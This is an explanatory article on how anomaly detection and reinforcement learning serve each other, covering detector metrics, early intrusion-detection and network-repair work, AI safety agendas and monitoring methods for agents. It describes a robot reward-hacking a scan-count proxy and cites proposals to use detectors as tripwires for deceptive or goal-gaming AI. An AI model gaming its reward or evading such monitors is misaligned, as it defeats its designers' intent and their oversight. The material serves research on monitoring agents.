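# Anomaly detection and reinforcement learning: how each is used for the other

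## What anomaly detection and reinforcement learning are and how each serves the other

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that depart substantially from what is normal. Banks use it to catch card fraud, factories to spot failing machines, and hospitals to find signs of disease. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a program, called the agent, to act well by giving it a numerical reward for the results of its actions. An agent trained in one set of conditions will sooner or later meet different ones, and an anomaly detector can raise an alarm when it does. Reinforcement learning can in turn be used to learn how to respond to an alarm or which suspicious record to inspect next.

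### Anomaly detection

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies in terms of probability. Normal data follow a distribution with a density p(x) that is high for common observations and low for rare ones, and anomalies are the observations for which p(x) is at or below some small number. Nobody knows the true distribution outside a few settings, such as the laws of physics, so a detector needs a model of normality estimated from examples. It uses this model to compute an anomaly score, which rises as the observation becomes less normal; the negative logarithm of p(x) is a common choice. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds the alarm threshold.

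A warehouse robot's motor temperature might follow a bell curve in normal running, with a mean of 40 degrees and a standard deviation of 5. Each reading can then be scored by its distance from the mean in standard deviations. About 95% of normal readings lie within 1.96 standard deviations, so a threshold of 1.96 gives a false-positive rate (the share of normal cases that raise an alarm) of 5%, or three false alarms a minute at one reading a second. Raising the threshold to 3 reduces this to roughly one false alarm every six minutes, but a motor running at 54 degrees because of a failing bearing would no longer raise an alarm.

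A detector can make two kinds of error, false alarms and missed anomalies, and moving the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other. Ruff and colleagues would accept more false alarms where a miss has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis, and fewer in monitoring systems that process a large stream of data. The *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) notes that operators can also set the threshold by how many people they have to investigate alarms. This is one reason to want a score from a detector and not just a yes or no, since the score can't be recovered from the yes or no.

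Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold first. It equals the probability that a random anomalous case scores higher than a random normal one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. If three normal trips by the robot score 1, 2 and 4, and two faulty trips score 3 and 5, the faulty trip scores higher in five of the six possible faulty-normal pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC measures only the ranking, so someone running the detector also needs the false-positive rate at the threshold in use and the detection delay, the number of steps between the start of an anomaly and the first alarm.

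It is hard to train an ordinary classifier to tell normal data from anomalous data, mostly because the anomalous examples are missing. *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons: anomalies are rare, they differ widely from one another, and many remain unknown until they happen, as with a new type of fraud. Labels also cost money, because they may require a pathologist or an aerospace engineer, and few companies will wreck a machine to obtain data on its failure. Even a good collection of labelled failures would not be enough, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, and new failures need not resemble past ones.

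Most detectors therefore learn from normal data alone, or from data their builders assume is mostly normal. But if a motor, for example, was already wearing out when engineers recorded its "normal" readings, the detector will treat that wear as normal. What is normal can also change over time, so a model fitted in one season may raise false alarms throughout the next.

A contextual anomaly is a value that is abnormal only in its context. For example, a motor temperature of 50 degrees may be normal after a robot has made a long climb with a full load, but anomalous when it has just left its charger. A group anomaly is a collection that is abnormal as a whole, though each member can look normal. Pang and colleagues give the example of fake accounts on a social network, which can each pass for a real account but can be detected by their dense links to one another. Both types matter a lot for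 agents, whose data come in sequences.

### Reinforcement learning

Suppose the same robot has to carry parcels from the shelves to a loading door. At each time step it is in some state, which includes its position, speed, battery charge and load. It chooses an action, such as accelerating, braking or turning, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The designers might set the reward at +10 for a delivered parcel, −50 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards.

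The agent's objective is the return, the sum of its rewards over time. Many versions discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) for every step of waiting:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.95, a delivery ten steps away is worth 10 × 0.95¹⁰, or about 6, and one twenty steps away about 3.6, so training favours the shorter route unless it adds collisions. The same policy can produce different trajectories on different days, so the goal is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards, as defined in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024). The agent tries actions without being told which one is correct, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards those that led to higher returns.

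The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next. The robot's position alone would not be enough to define its state, because a robot at rest and a robot at full speed may occupy the same spot but be in different places a second later.

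Real robots rarely observe the full state of their environment. They cannot see behind a shelf, for example, and may have no sensor for oil on the floor. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the environment is still an MDP, but the agent receives only an incomplete description of the state. The agent can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state. According to *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), POMDP algorithms typically compute this belief from the previous belief, the last action and the new observation, although deep learning researchers more often use a neural network with memory.

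A few observations can change a belief quickly. Suppose one robot in a hundred has a worn wheel, which slips on nine starts out of ten, while a sound wheel slips on one start out of ten. After one slip, the probability of wear rises from 1% to about 8%. It reaches 45% after a second slip in a row and 88% after a third.

### What changes when a detector monitors an agent

Every action a reinforcement learning agent takes alters the next state, so its policy helps to generate its own later inputs. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for detectors, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) treat this as the structural difference between agents and classifiers, since an image classifier has no influence on the next picture it receives. One fault can therefore lead to others. In an example from *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller, Illium and colleagues, 2022), a robot drives over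 a shelf that someone has moved, and the fallen products then block its way and damage it. None of this was in its training data, and each step takes the robot further from the situations it was trained on.

What counts as "normal" therefore depends on the policy. If engineers retrain the robot and it starts using a different aisle, a detector fitted to the old trajectories may raise alarms even though nothing is wrong.

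The other difference is that a transition can be abnormal even when every state in it looks ordinary. Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second brakes hard, and a moment later it is moving at 0.95 metres per second. Both speeds are common, but a healthy robot would slow down more under full braking. A detector that scores states one at a time cannot detect this anomaly, because doing so requires knowing the action and its expected effect. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the size of its prediction error can serve as the anomaly score.

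Mittag and colleagues measured how much harder such cases are by running eight detectors against nine kinds of fault in a simulated moon lander. When they added random noise to the lander's readings, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.999. When they replaced each reading with one from a few steps earlier, so that every reading was genuine but out of date, the best result was 0.697. The best result was 0.636 for a fault that altered the lander's motion only while the policy commanded the main engine to fire. Because the study used one simulated vehicle and one trained policy, its figures are better evidence of which faults are hard to detect than of how well detectors would work in a warehouse.

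Errors can also persist over time. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) points out that a smudge on a camera lens produces the same systematic error over a long run of readings, whereas much earlier work tested detectors on noise drawn afresh at every step. Each smudged frame may be only slightly odd, so the evidence is in the run of frames, as it was with the slipping wheel.

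### Four ways to combine them

The most direct combination is a detector that monitors a trained agent. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) aims to detect states "beyond the scope" of a policy, in which its decisions may be poor or unsafe. In the warehouse, an alarm could trigger a switch to a more conservative fallback policy that slows the robot down or parks it.

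Designers can also use a detector's anomaly score to train the agent. If they subtract a multiple of the score from the reward at every step, the robot learns to stay in conditions that the detector's model covers well, which is useful if the training data came from a few safe aisles. If they add the score instead, the robot earns a bonus for going where it has not been, which is useful for exploring in a simulator where collisions do no damage.

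Reinforcement learning can in turn supply the response to an alarm. The choices might be to carry on, stop for inspection or call a technician, each with its own penalty. In the slipping-wheel example, suppose the penalty is 2 points for a stop and 50 for a collision, and a robot with a worn wheel collides on one trip in five. The expected penalty for carrying on is then 10 points times the probability of wear, so stopping is better once that probability passes 20%. The robot should continue after one slip (8%) and stop after two (45%). This decision needs only simple arithmetic. Learning becomes worthwhile when the probabilities are unknown, or when the current choice affects what the robot will find out later, as when driving slowly for a minute would reveal whether the wheel is worn.

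The remaining combination uses reinforcement learning to build the detector itself. A warehouse may have logs of a hundred thousand trips, of which a technician has checked only fifty. An agent could learn which trip the technician should check next, with a reward for each confirmed fault. *Deep Anomaly Detection and Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is an example of this kind of work. A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the inferred reward as its model of an agent's normal behaviour. It could apply to human forklift drivers as well as to robots, since it needs only their trajectories.

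### What an alarm can mean

A detector that monitors an agent may be reacting to any of three situations. First, the environment may be unfamiliar. For example, a warehouse may have a new floor, or people may now walk where only robots used to drive. The literature calls such conditions out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the data on which the agent or detector trained. Second, the warehouse may be unchanged, but part of the robot, such as a camera or a motor, may have failed. Third, the environment and the hardware may both be fine, but the policy may be skilfully pursuing the wrong goal.

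It is hard to tell an unfamiliar environment from a broken part. Nasvytis and colleagues divide anomalies by which part of the MDP changes. Sensory anomalies alter what the agent observes but not the environment's dynamics, and can turn a fully observed problem into a partially observed one. Semantic anomalies alter the dynamics. This division is mathematically clean, but it does not separate faults that need repair from unfamiliar conditions. A weak motor and an unusually heavy parcel both make the robot accelerate too slowly, so both count as changed dynamics. A detector that uses only states and actions may give them the same score, even though only the motor needs repair.

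A wrong goal is a different problem because the agent's own history doesn't show what normal behavior should be. Suppose the designers reward the robot for every parcel scanned at the loading door, and it learns to carry one parcel back and forth past the scanner. The robot is trained on the scan count, which is a proxy reward. The true reward, the outcome the designers want, is parcels delivered. Reward hacking means gaining high proxy reward in a way that fails the designers' purpose. A detector fitted to this robot's trajectories would classify the shuttling as normal, since the robot does it all day. To flag it, the detector needs another reference, such as a trusted policy, which is one that people have checked and found acceptable.

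None of these scores measures danger. Müller and colleagues call it a common misconception that all anomalies are dangerous, and many in the warehouse are harmless, such as a repainted wall, a parcel in an odd wrapper, or a day with no orders. The converse mistake, assuming that all dangers are anomalies, is probably more dangerous. If the robot has always cut the corner at a blind crossing, and its training data contain no pedestrian there, then cutting the corner gets a low anomaly score every time, even on the day somebody steps out.

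## The early papers and the research agendas they set

The two directions of research began separately. In 2000 a security researcher was training an attack detector with feedback from the computer it monitored, and by 2004 a program was learning to repair a broken network connection. Calls for detectors to monitor learning agents came later, in AI safety agendas from 2016 onwards. In 2022 Müller and colleagues tried to define anomaly detection for such agents and found most existing tests too easy.

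### Learning to respond to attacks and faults

Cannady (2000), in *Next Generation Intrusion Detection*, trained a small neural network to recognise denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a computer with traffic until it cannot serve its users. Security systems of the time needed an engineer to write a rule for each new attack or retrain a neural network from scratch. Cannady's network instead learned while it was running. Its input was a list of ten simulated network events, and its output was the probability of an attack.

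The training signal was the health of the protected computer, s, which runs from 0 (stopped) to 1 (working at its best) and combines measurements such as processor load and free memory. A flooded computer slows down, so Cannady used 1 − s as the output that the network should have given:

new weight = old weight + (1 − s) × ((1 − s) − output)

The quantity 1 − s appears twice because it also sets the speed of learning. Suppose an attack has cut the computer's health to 0.2, and the network puts the probability of an attack at 0.1. The correction is 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.1), or 0.56. If the computer's health is 0.9 and the network outputs 0.8, the correction is 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.8), or −0.07. Both errors have a size of 0.7, but the network learns eight times faster from the missed attack than from the false alarm.

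In the main experiment, Cannady simulated a "ping flood", a rapid stream of requests that each require a reply. The network's error on the full attack pattern was 97.7% before training and 2.2% the second time it received the pattern. Training on the ping flood alone also reduced its error on a different flood, the UDP packet storm, from 93.3% to 2.2%. Cannady compared the network's results with a 15% error rate for commercial systems, but the comparison is weak because the network repeatedly received a few simulated patterns and the paper gives no false-positive rate for normal traffic.

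The health signal also limits what such a detector can learn. An intruder who slowly copies files barely affects the processor load, so s hardly changes. A rush of legitimate customers lowers s, which would train the network to treat them as attackers.

Although Cannady describes the method as modified reinforcement learning, the neural network chooses no actions, and every example comes with a target output. The method is closer to supervised learning in which the computer supplies the labels. A dissertation from the same year, *An Adaptive Neural Network Approach to Intrusion Detection and Response*, added an action to limit the damage, again in a simulated network.

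Network repair fits the reinforcement learning framework much better. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomic Network Repair*, Littman, Ravi and colleagues (2004) built a program that restores a computer's connection after a failure. The fault is the hidden state. Some actions are tests, such as checking whether another machine replies, and others are repairs, such as renewing the computer's lease on a network address. Each action takes time, and the program looks for the policy that minimizes the expected time to restore the connection. Its belief is the set of faults consistent with the results so far, weighted by how common each fault is.

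The paper's worked example has two possible faults, A (25% of cases) and B (75%). Renewing the lease repairs A in 2.5 seconds but fails on B after 1 second. A slower repair called FixIP works on both and takes 20 seconds. Two quick tests, DefaultGateway and PingIP, can each tell A from B. The expected repair time depends on what the program does first:

| First action | Expected time to repair |
|---|---|
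| FixIP | 20.000 seconds |
| Renew the lease, then FixIP if that fails | 16.375 seconds |
| PingIP, then the best repair for the fault | 15.825 seconds |
| DefaultGateway, then the best repair for the fault | 15.675 seconds |

DefaultGateway takes 0.05 seconds and repairs nothing, but running it first saves more than four seconds on average compared with going straight to FixIP. PingIP gives the same information and takes slightly longer when the fault is B.

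That calculation assumes a known list of faults, which a real program does not have. Littman and colleagues solved this by treating each recorded repair episode as a separate possible fault. *An Instance-Based State Representation for Network Repair*, a longer paper they published the same year, develops the idea. For the experiment they wrote a second program, the "breaker", which damaged the network settings of a Windows XP computer in one of seven ways about every two minutes. The repair program could choose from twelve tests and three repairs.

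After 95 repairs it had learned a sensible policy. It renewed the lease only if three tests had failed, and otherwise it usually tried a cached address before the slower FixIP. In two cases it went straight to FixIP, which Littman and colleagues attributed to too little exploration. They did not compare the policy with a fixed repair script, so the experiment does not show how much time the learning saved. The breaker also chose its faults with equal probability, which real faults are unlikely to have.

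Trying out repairs is harmless on one test computer but disruptive in a data centre. Zhu and Yuan (2007) presented the approach at a conference on dependable systems in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Automatic Error Recovery*. Shani and Meek (2009), in *Improving Existing Fault Recovery Policies*, then examined how to learn a recovery policy without any exploration. They estimated that restarting a service takes 5 seconds, rebooting a machine about ten minutes and reinstalling its software about two hours, while a technician might take two weeks. A common hand-made policy tries the quickest plausible repair a few times and then moves on to a slower one.

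Operators would not let a program experiment by reinstalling healthy machines, but data centres keep logs of what the hand-made policy did and whether it worked. Shani and Meek fitted a POMDP to such logs, with the machine's faults as hidden states and error messages, some of them false, as observations, then computed a new policy for the fitted model. In their largest simulation, with eight faults, the hand-made policy had an average cost of 28,978 units and the learned policy 18,303, or 37% less. A model given the true fault labels reached 15,693.

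They also tried a shortcut that doesn't use the model. It averages the logged cost of each action after each exact history of messages and repairs, then picks the action with the lowest average. With eight faults, its cost was 54,585, almost twice that of the policy it was meant to improve. Most long histories rarely occur in the logs, so their averages are based on very few cases. The fitted model does better because it can combine evidence from different histories that indicate the same fault.

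Shani and Meek suggest that, before switching to the new policy, operators run the old policy in the fitted model and compare its predicted cost with the cost in the logs. A gap of more than 20%, for instance, would suggest that the model is wrong. A good match is weaker evidence that the model is right, because the new policy may take actions that the old one seldom tried. The simulator was itself a POMDP, which favours a method that assumes one.

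In both repair projects, the learned policy takes over after something else has reported the failure, but a robot in an unfamiliar aisle may get no such report.

### What the safety agendas asked of detectors

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists robustness to distributional change as one of its research problems. A machine learning system may perform badly on data unlike its training data without its outputs showing a problem. Safety checks that depend on learned components have the same weakness. For example, if a robot uses a vision system to check whether the route ahead is clear, the check can fail silently when the robot enters a building unlike any in the training data.

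The paper describes recognising one's own ignorance as a key but rare skill. For a detector, this means recognising unfamiliar conditions with few or no labels, because designers have plenty of labelled data during training but almost none after deployment.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) extended the task beyond detecting what a system does not know. It suggests that detectors should also warn human operators of hazards and flag new kinds of misuse, such as cyberattacks that use machine learning. Misuse is harder to detect than hazards because the people responsible may use machine learning to evade the detector. The paper also suggests that detectors could identify where an anomaly comes from. An alarm alone can justify stopping a robot, but if it also identifies the left camera as the source, a technician knows what to replace.

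*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) goes furthest. It proposes using anomaly detection to find AI systems that deceive people, pursue unexpected goals or game a proxy, and to do so early enough for people to act. A detector could send the case to a human or start a conservative fallback policy. It could also serve as a tripwire for AI systems that people do not yet consider safe.

This is a much bigger request than the one made in 2016. An agent's own history can serve as the reference for detecting unfamiliar conditions, but not for detecting a wrong goal, as with the robot that shuttled one parcel past the scanner.

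### Were the early tests too easy?

Müller and colleagues reviewed the detectors that researchers had built for reinforcement learning by 2022 and concluded that most of the work was traditional anomaly detection "in disguise". An experimenter can record a trained agent's observations as images or feature vectors and score each one separately with a standard detector. The agent supplies the data, but the score does not depend on its actions or the order of its observations.

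One of their examples is a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activations inside the agent's network lie from their usual values. Its tests included random noise and observations from a different environment. A second detector used the policy's entropy, a measure of how undecided it is between actions, to recognise game levels the agent had not trained on. Another test flipped the agent's observations upside down. Müller and colleagues thought an ordinary computer vision model could very likely detect such visible changes, but they did not test this. They also called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can edit the agent's observations directly and use the internals of its network to choose the edits.

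They credited one earlier paper with treating changed dynamics as the anomaly and requiring detection within a short time. But its anomalies were all sensor problems: random noise, a dead sensor, a miscalibrated sensor, and noise that grows over time. Only the growing noise came close to what they wanted, because it is non-stationary, meaning its statistics change over time.

Later evidence mostly supports the criticism. In the 2026 moon-lander tests by Mittag and colleagues, the best detector was almost perfect on random noise but much weaker when the readings were genuine but slightly out of date. Testing on noise alone would have made the problem seem nearly solved.

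Simple sensor faults are worth detecting, even though success on them is poor evidence that a detector can handle anything subtler. Müller and colleagues go too far when they suggest that detecting these faults may not be worthwhile because designers can anticipate them and train the agent to cope. A robot that drives well with one dead sensor may not cope when the next one fails, and an early alarm would let someone replace the first.

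### The tension between generalising and detecting

An agent generalises when it performs well in conditions it did not meet in training. Methods for improving generalisation usually teach the agent to ignore whatever is irrelevant to its task. In domain randomisation, designers vary the simulated environment so much that the agent cannot rely on incidental details such as wall colour. Other methods train the agent's network to treat two states as equivalent if they lead to similar rewards and dynamics.

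Müller and colleagues point out that a detector may need the information that this training removes. They imagine an autonomous car whose only goal is to drive from one point on a highway to another. Because it has learned to ignore the landscape, it might ignore the first signs of a forest fire. The fire is irrelevant to the objective the designers wrote down, but the passengers would want to know about it.

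The problem is worst when the written objective is flawed, because information that is irrelevant to the wrong objective may be essential to the right one. Agents that keep learning after deployment raise a similar worry, because an agent that adapts to whatever it meets will make each new situation familiar, including those that should have raised an alarm. Müller and colleagues suggest that the agent could use an anomaly score to decide whether to keep adapting.

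They call this the generalisation-detection dilemma. They leave open whether better generalisation makes detection worse, but conjecture that an agent can act sensibly in new conditions while still reporting them as new.

Whether the detector can detect the fire probably depends largely on where it gets its input. If it reads the agent's internal activations, and training has removed information about the fire from them, it can't detect the fire at any threshold. A separate detector that reads the camera images still has that information, but it may also raise an alarm at a repainted wall, since a repainted wall and a fire both look unfamiliar.

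Somebody therefore has to specify which changes are harmless. Müller and colleagues point to the "operational design domain", a specification in which engineers set out the conditions under which a vehicle must be safe, such as any weather or any traffic. Anything the engineers didn't think to list would still raise an alarm, which is useful if there is a fire but also causes false alarms when the change is harmless.

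### The block contextual MDP

Müller and colleagues defined the task formally using a model from *Block Contextual MDPs for Continual Learning* (Sodhani, Meier and colleagues, 2021). The model combines two extensions of the ordinary MDP. A contextual MDP is a family of MDPs, one for each value of a context c (*Contextualize Me*, 2022). For a warehouse robot, the context might be the condition of the floor, with one set of transition probabilities for dry concrete and another for wet. In a block MDP, the observations may change, for example when the warehouse gets new lighting, while the underlying states, dynamics and rewards stay the same (*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, 2020).

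A block contextual MDP allows both kinds of change. It consists of a set of contexts C, a set of states S, a set of actions A and a function M that gives the dynamics and the observation space for each context:

M(c) = {T_c, S_c}

Müller and colleagues preferred this model to similar ones because it lets the context change in the middle of an episode. A robot that drives onto a patch of oil needs an alarm within a few time steps, because it may hit something before the trip ends.

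They then divide the contexts into two groups, normal and anomalous. The groups do not overlap, and every context that is not normal is anomalous. The goal is to find a density p such that

p(c) > p(c′) for every normal context c and every anomalous context c′

The detector is not given the context, so it has to infer the context from the agent's data. Its training data also come from only some of the normal contexts.

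One good feature of this definition is that the anomaly is a lasting condition, like the smudged lens, and not a single strange reading.

The inequality is very strict, however. A detector that satisfied it and used low density as its anomaly score would rank every anomalous context above every normal one, giving an AUROC of 1. If p is the true frequency of each context, the inequality may be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the warehouse floor is dry on 95% of days and oily from a leaking forklift on 4%, and on the remaining 1% staff walk the aisles to count the stock. The managers regard stocktaking as normal and the oil as anomalous, but the oil is four times as common, so the true frequencies violate the inequality.

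One way out is to let p be any function the detector can learn, since Müller and colleagues write of finding a "suitable" p. A function equal to 1 for normal contexts and 0 for anomalous ones then always satisfies the condition. But the condition then means only that a perfect detector separates the two groups, which is true but doesn't help in building one.

Neither reading involves harm. The stocktaking days are normal, yet they may be the most dangerous days of the year because people walk where the robots drive. Müller and colleagues leave danger to a separate decision after detection.

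The sharp division into two groups is also a problem. Wheels wear down gradually, and a wheel just inside the permitted limit behaves almost exactly like one just outside it. The definition puts them in different groups, but no detector could distinguish them by the robot's movements.

Moreover, a detector trained on only some of the normal contexts has no information about the others. Müller and colleagues therefore restate the task as detecting whether the agent is in a familiar or an unfamiliar context. This is more achievable, but it is a different task, because a normal context can be unfamiliar. For example, the managers consider the robot's first stocktaking day normal, even though the detector's training data included no such day.

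The assumption that the detector can infer the context also fails in some cases. Worn brakes and good brakes produce the same data until the robot brakes, so what a detector can infer depends on the policy's actions. Mittag and colleagues, for example, found that a fault affecting the lander only while its main engine was firing was very hard to detect. Littman and colleagues' network repair program dealt with such ambiguity by taking a low-effort action whose result would differ between the possible faults. A robot could similarly tap its brakes in an empty aisle. The definition excludes such tests because its detector only observes the data.

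Rewards are also missing. The context determines the dynamics and the observations, so a robot that games its reward in an ordinary warehouse is in a normal context. *OIL-AD* (2024) keeps the strict division into normal and anomalous but applies it to sequences of states and actions. It attributes anomalies either to unexpected transitions or to an "anomalous intention", where the agent pursues a different reward. This covers wrong goals if someone can supply sequences from agents known to have the right ones. It still assumes that no normal agent produces the same sequence as an anomalous one, which is doubtful for short recordings.

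### Six desiderata for later work

Müller and colleagues also listed six desiderata for future problems in the field:

1. There is enough data to model normality, though not to model anomalies. In a driving simulator, the designers might provide a few training tracks on which nobody ever crosses the street.
2. Anomalies have a meaning within the environment and change over time. Examples are road workers who appear now and then, or an unknown traffic sign.
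3. The detector receives no rewards after deployment, because computing them may require human supervision or costly equipment.
4. The designers choose when to train the detector and what it can see. Training it together with the agent means that normal behaviour keeps changing as the agent learns, while training it afterwards requires extra runs. The detector may have access to the agent's network, or only to its states and actions if, for example, a manufacturer wants to protect a trade secret.
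5. False alarms and missed anomalies are few, and the detection delay is short. Frequent false alarms would tire the operators and keep switching the robot between policies.
6. There is a suitable response to an alarm, such as a switch to a more conservative policy or a handover to a human.

The ban on rewards excludes the easy case in which rewards are available after deployment and only a drop in performance matters. Müller and colleagues note that a statistical comparison with the training rewards already gives good results there. They also accept that requiring meaningful anomalies limits how widely each test applies. A test built around road workers will reveal little about a warehouse, whereas anyone can add random noise to any environment.

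They suggested reusing exploration methods as anomaly detectors. One such method trains a network to predict the outputs of a second network with random weights. The predictions become accurate for states the agent has visited often and stay poor elsewhere, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar state. This error can serve as an exploration bonus during training and could serve as an anomaly score after deployment. In their view, though, such methods cover only the consequences of short-term decisions. They also proposed using the prediction error of a learned dynamics model.

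Researchers have since taken up several of the desiderata. *OIL-AD* assumes that the detector sees only normal sequences and knows neither the rewards nor the dynamics. This matches the requirements for normal data and no rewards, and the option of watching the agent from outside. In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues introduced more realistic anomalies, with errors that persist over time, and the 2026 benchmark by Mittag and colleagues includes faults that depend on the agent's own actions. The revised version of *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which uses the Mahalanobis distance, also cites Müller and colleagues for the importance of anomaly detection to safe reinforcement learning.

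None of these early papers sets out both directions. Cannady's dissertation joins detection to response, but to protect a computer network, not to monitor a learning agent. The repair papers describe systems that learn a response but take the report of a failure as given. Müller and colleagues come closest, suggesting that a second reinforcement learning agent could generate the anomalies for a test. But they develop only the detection side, and describe the response as a domain-dependent question that others could study separately.

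## Building a detector for an agent in unfamiliar conditions

Anyone who builds a detector for a trained agent has to decide what to measure, because no single score responds to every kind of fault. The procedure around that decision is much the same in each case:

1. Decide what the detector may observe. If the agent's network is open to inspection, the detector can read the probability that the policy gives to each action, or the activations of the network's inner layers. Otherwise it has only the states and actions.
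2. Freeze the policy and record trajectories in normal conditions.
3. Choose a signal, meaning a quantity that should change when conditions do.
4. Fit a model of the signal to most of the recordings, and keep the rest for setting the alarm threshold.
5. Score each new step as it arrives, without using later data.

The recordings need not be extensive. For their moon-lander benchmark, Mittag and colleagues fitted each detector to thirty trajectories of at most 500 steps. But the recordings should contain the action the policy commanded, which may differ from the one the hardware carried out. If a car's policy commands full braking and worn brakes deliver half, a detector that receives "half braking" as its input will miss the fault, because the car slows down as expected for half braking.

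### A braking car

Suppose a self-driving car at 20 metres per second brakes. A dynamics model predicts a speed of 18 at the next step, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but the measured speed is 18.8. Normal speeds for this car have a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 4. There are two obvious ways to score the reading:

distance from normal speeds = |18.8 − 17| / 4 = 0.45

distance from the prediction = |18.8 − 18| / 0.2 = 4

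About two-thirds of normal speeds lie further from the mean than this one, so no sensible threshold on speed alone would raise an alarm. But if prediction errors follow a bell curve, an error of four standard deviations should occur only about once in 16,000 steps, so something is probably wrong with the brakes or the road.

The second score takes more work because it requires fitting a dynamics model that accurately predicts both the speed and the uncertainty of that prediction. If the true standard deviation were 0.8, the same reading would be unremarkable.

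### Signals from the agent's own network

The cheapest signal is the policy's own indecision. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, scored each state by the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its probability over many actions:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), summed over the actions a

A detector that uses the entropy of the agent's policy needs no fitting. Training pushes the agent to settle on good actions, so entropy should fall in the states it trains on and stay higher elsewhere. With four actions, a policy that gives one action a probability of 97% and the others 1% each has an entropy of 0.17, while a policy that gives each action 25% has an entropy of 1.39.

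The results were modest. Sedlmeier and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. In each of 40 runs, they trained an agent on four levels, then compared its policy's entropy on those levels with its entropy on new ones. Eight agents learned to play well enough to test. For these, the entropy of the fully trained policy had a median AUROC of 0.63, slightly below three standard detectors fitted to the game's images (0.65 to 0.69). A snapshot of the policy after its first training update did better, at 0.74.

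This fits poorly with the theory behind the method. Entropy should separate familiar from unfamiliar states because training has lowered it on the familiar ones, but a single update has barely begun to do that. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and then narrows to those that matter for playing. If so, the early snapshot works as a crude image detector, and its score has little to do with how sure the deployed policy is.

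Entropy is also unreliable in two cases. A policy may be undecided in a normal state because two actions are equally good, as when a robot can pass a pillar on either side. Neural networks can also be confidently wrong about inputs unlike any they trained on, so entropy can stay low in the unfamiliar conditions the detector is meant to catch.

Zhang and colleagues used the network's inner activations instead. They take the output f(s) of the layer just before the final one and group the recorded states by the action that the policy chose. For each action c they compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations. The score of a new state is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest group:

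M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix puts distances into units of normal spread and accounts for activations that usually rise and fall together. To save computation, Zhang and colleagues first compress the activations into fewer dimensions. If each group follows a multivariate bell curve, the distance to a state's own group follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold without any anomalous examples. With ten dimensions and a target false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 18.3.

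Bad data among the recordings, such as a few smudged camera frames, may inflate the covariance so much that similar bad data counts as normal. A robust estimate addresses this by searching for the subset of a chosen size whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant (roughly, the most tightly packed subset) and ignoring everything else. When the recordings contained contaminated states, the robust version did as well as the plain one or significantly better.

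Zhang and colleagues also ran their detector while the agent was still learning. Because the activations change with every update, the researchers re-estimated the groups from a moving window of recent data and removed the detected outliers from training. For the first half of training, the algorithm adds states to its store of normal examples without testing them, so the approach depends on the early data containing fairly few outliers.

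As with the forest fire, both scores may fail to detect things the network learned to ignore in training. Neither score compares an action with its effect, so they would not detect the car's weak brakes until the brakes led the car into a situation that looked strange.

### Density and reconstruction error

A detector without access to the network can model the states directly. Kernel density estimation places a small bump over each of the n recorded states and adds the bumps up:

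p(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Here K is the shape of the bump, h is its width and d is the number of readings in a state. The anomaly score is −log p(x), which is high where few recorded states lie nearby. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this score works when normal states form several separate clusters or a curved band. Estimating p(x) accurately gets much harder as d grows. Dividing each of the lander's eight readings into ten ranges gives 100 million cells, but the thirty recordings contain at most 15,000 states.

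For camera images, an autoencoder is more practical. This is a pair of networks, one (f) that compresses its input to a short code and another (g) that reconstructs the input from the code:

score = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

After training on normal images alone, the pair should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly. But a powerful autoencoder can learn to copy almost any image, including unfamiliar ones.

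Density can detect some faults outside the sensors. In the lander benchmark, it was the best signal for a stuck engine control, which repeats one action whatever the policy commands. Repeating the wrong action soon takes the lander to positions and speeds it rarely reaches.

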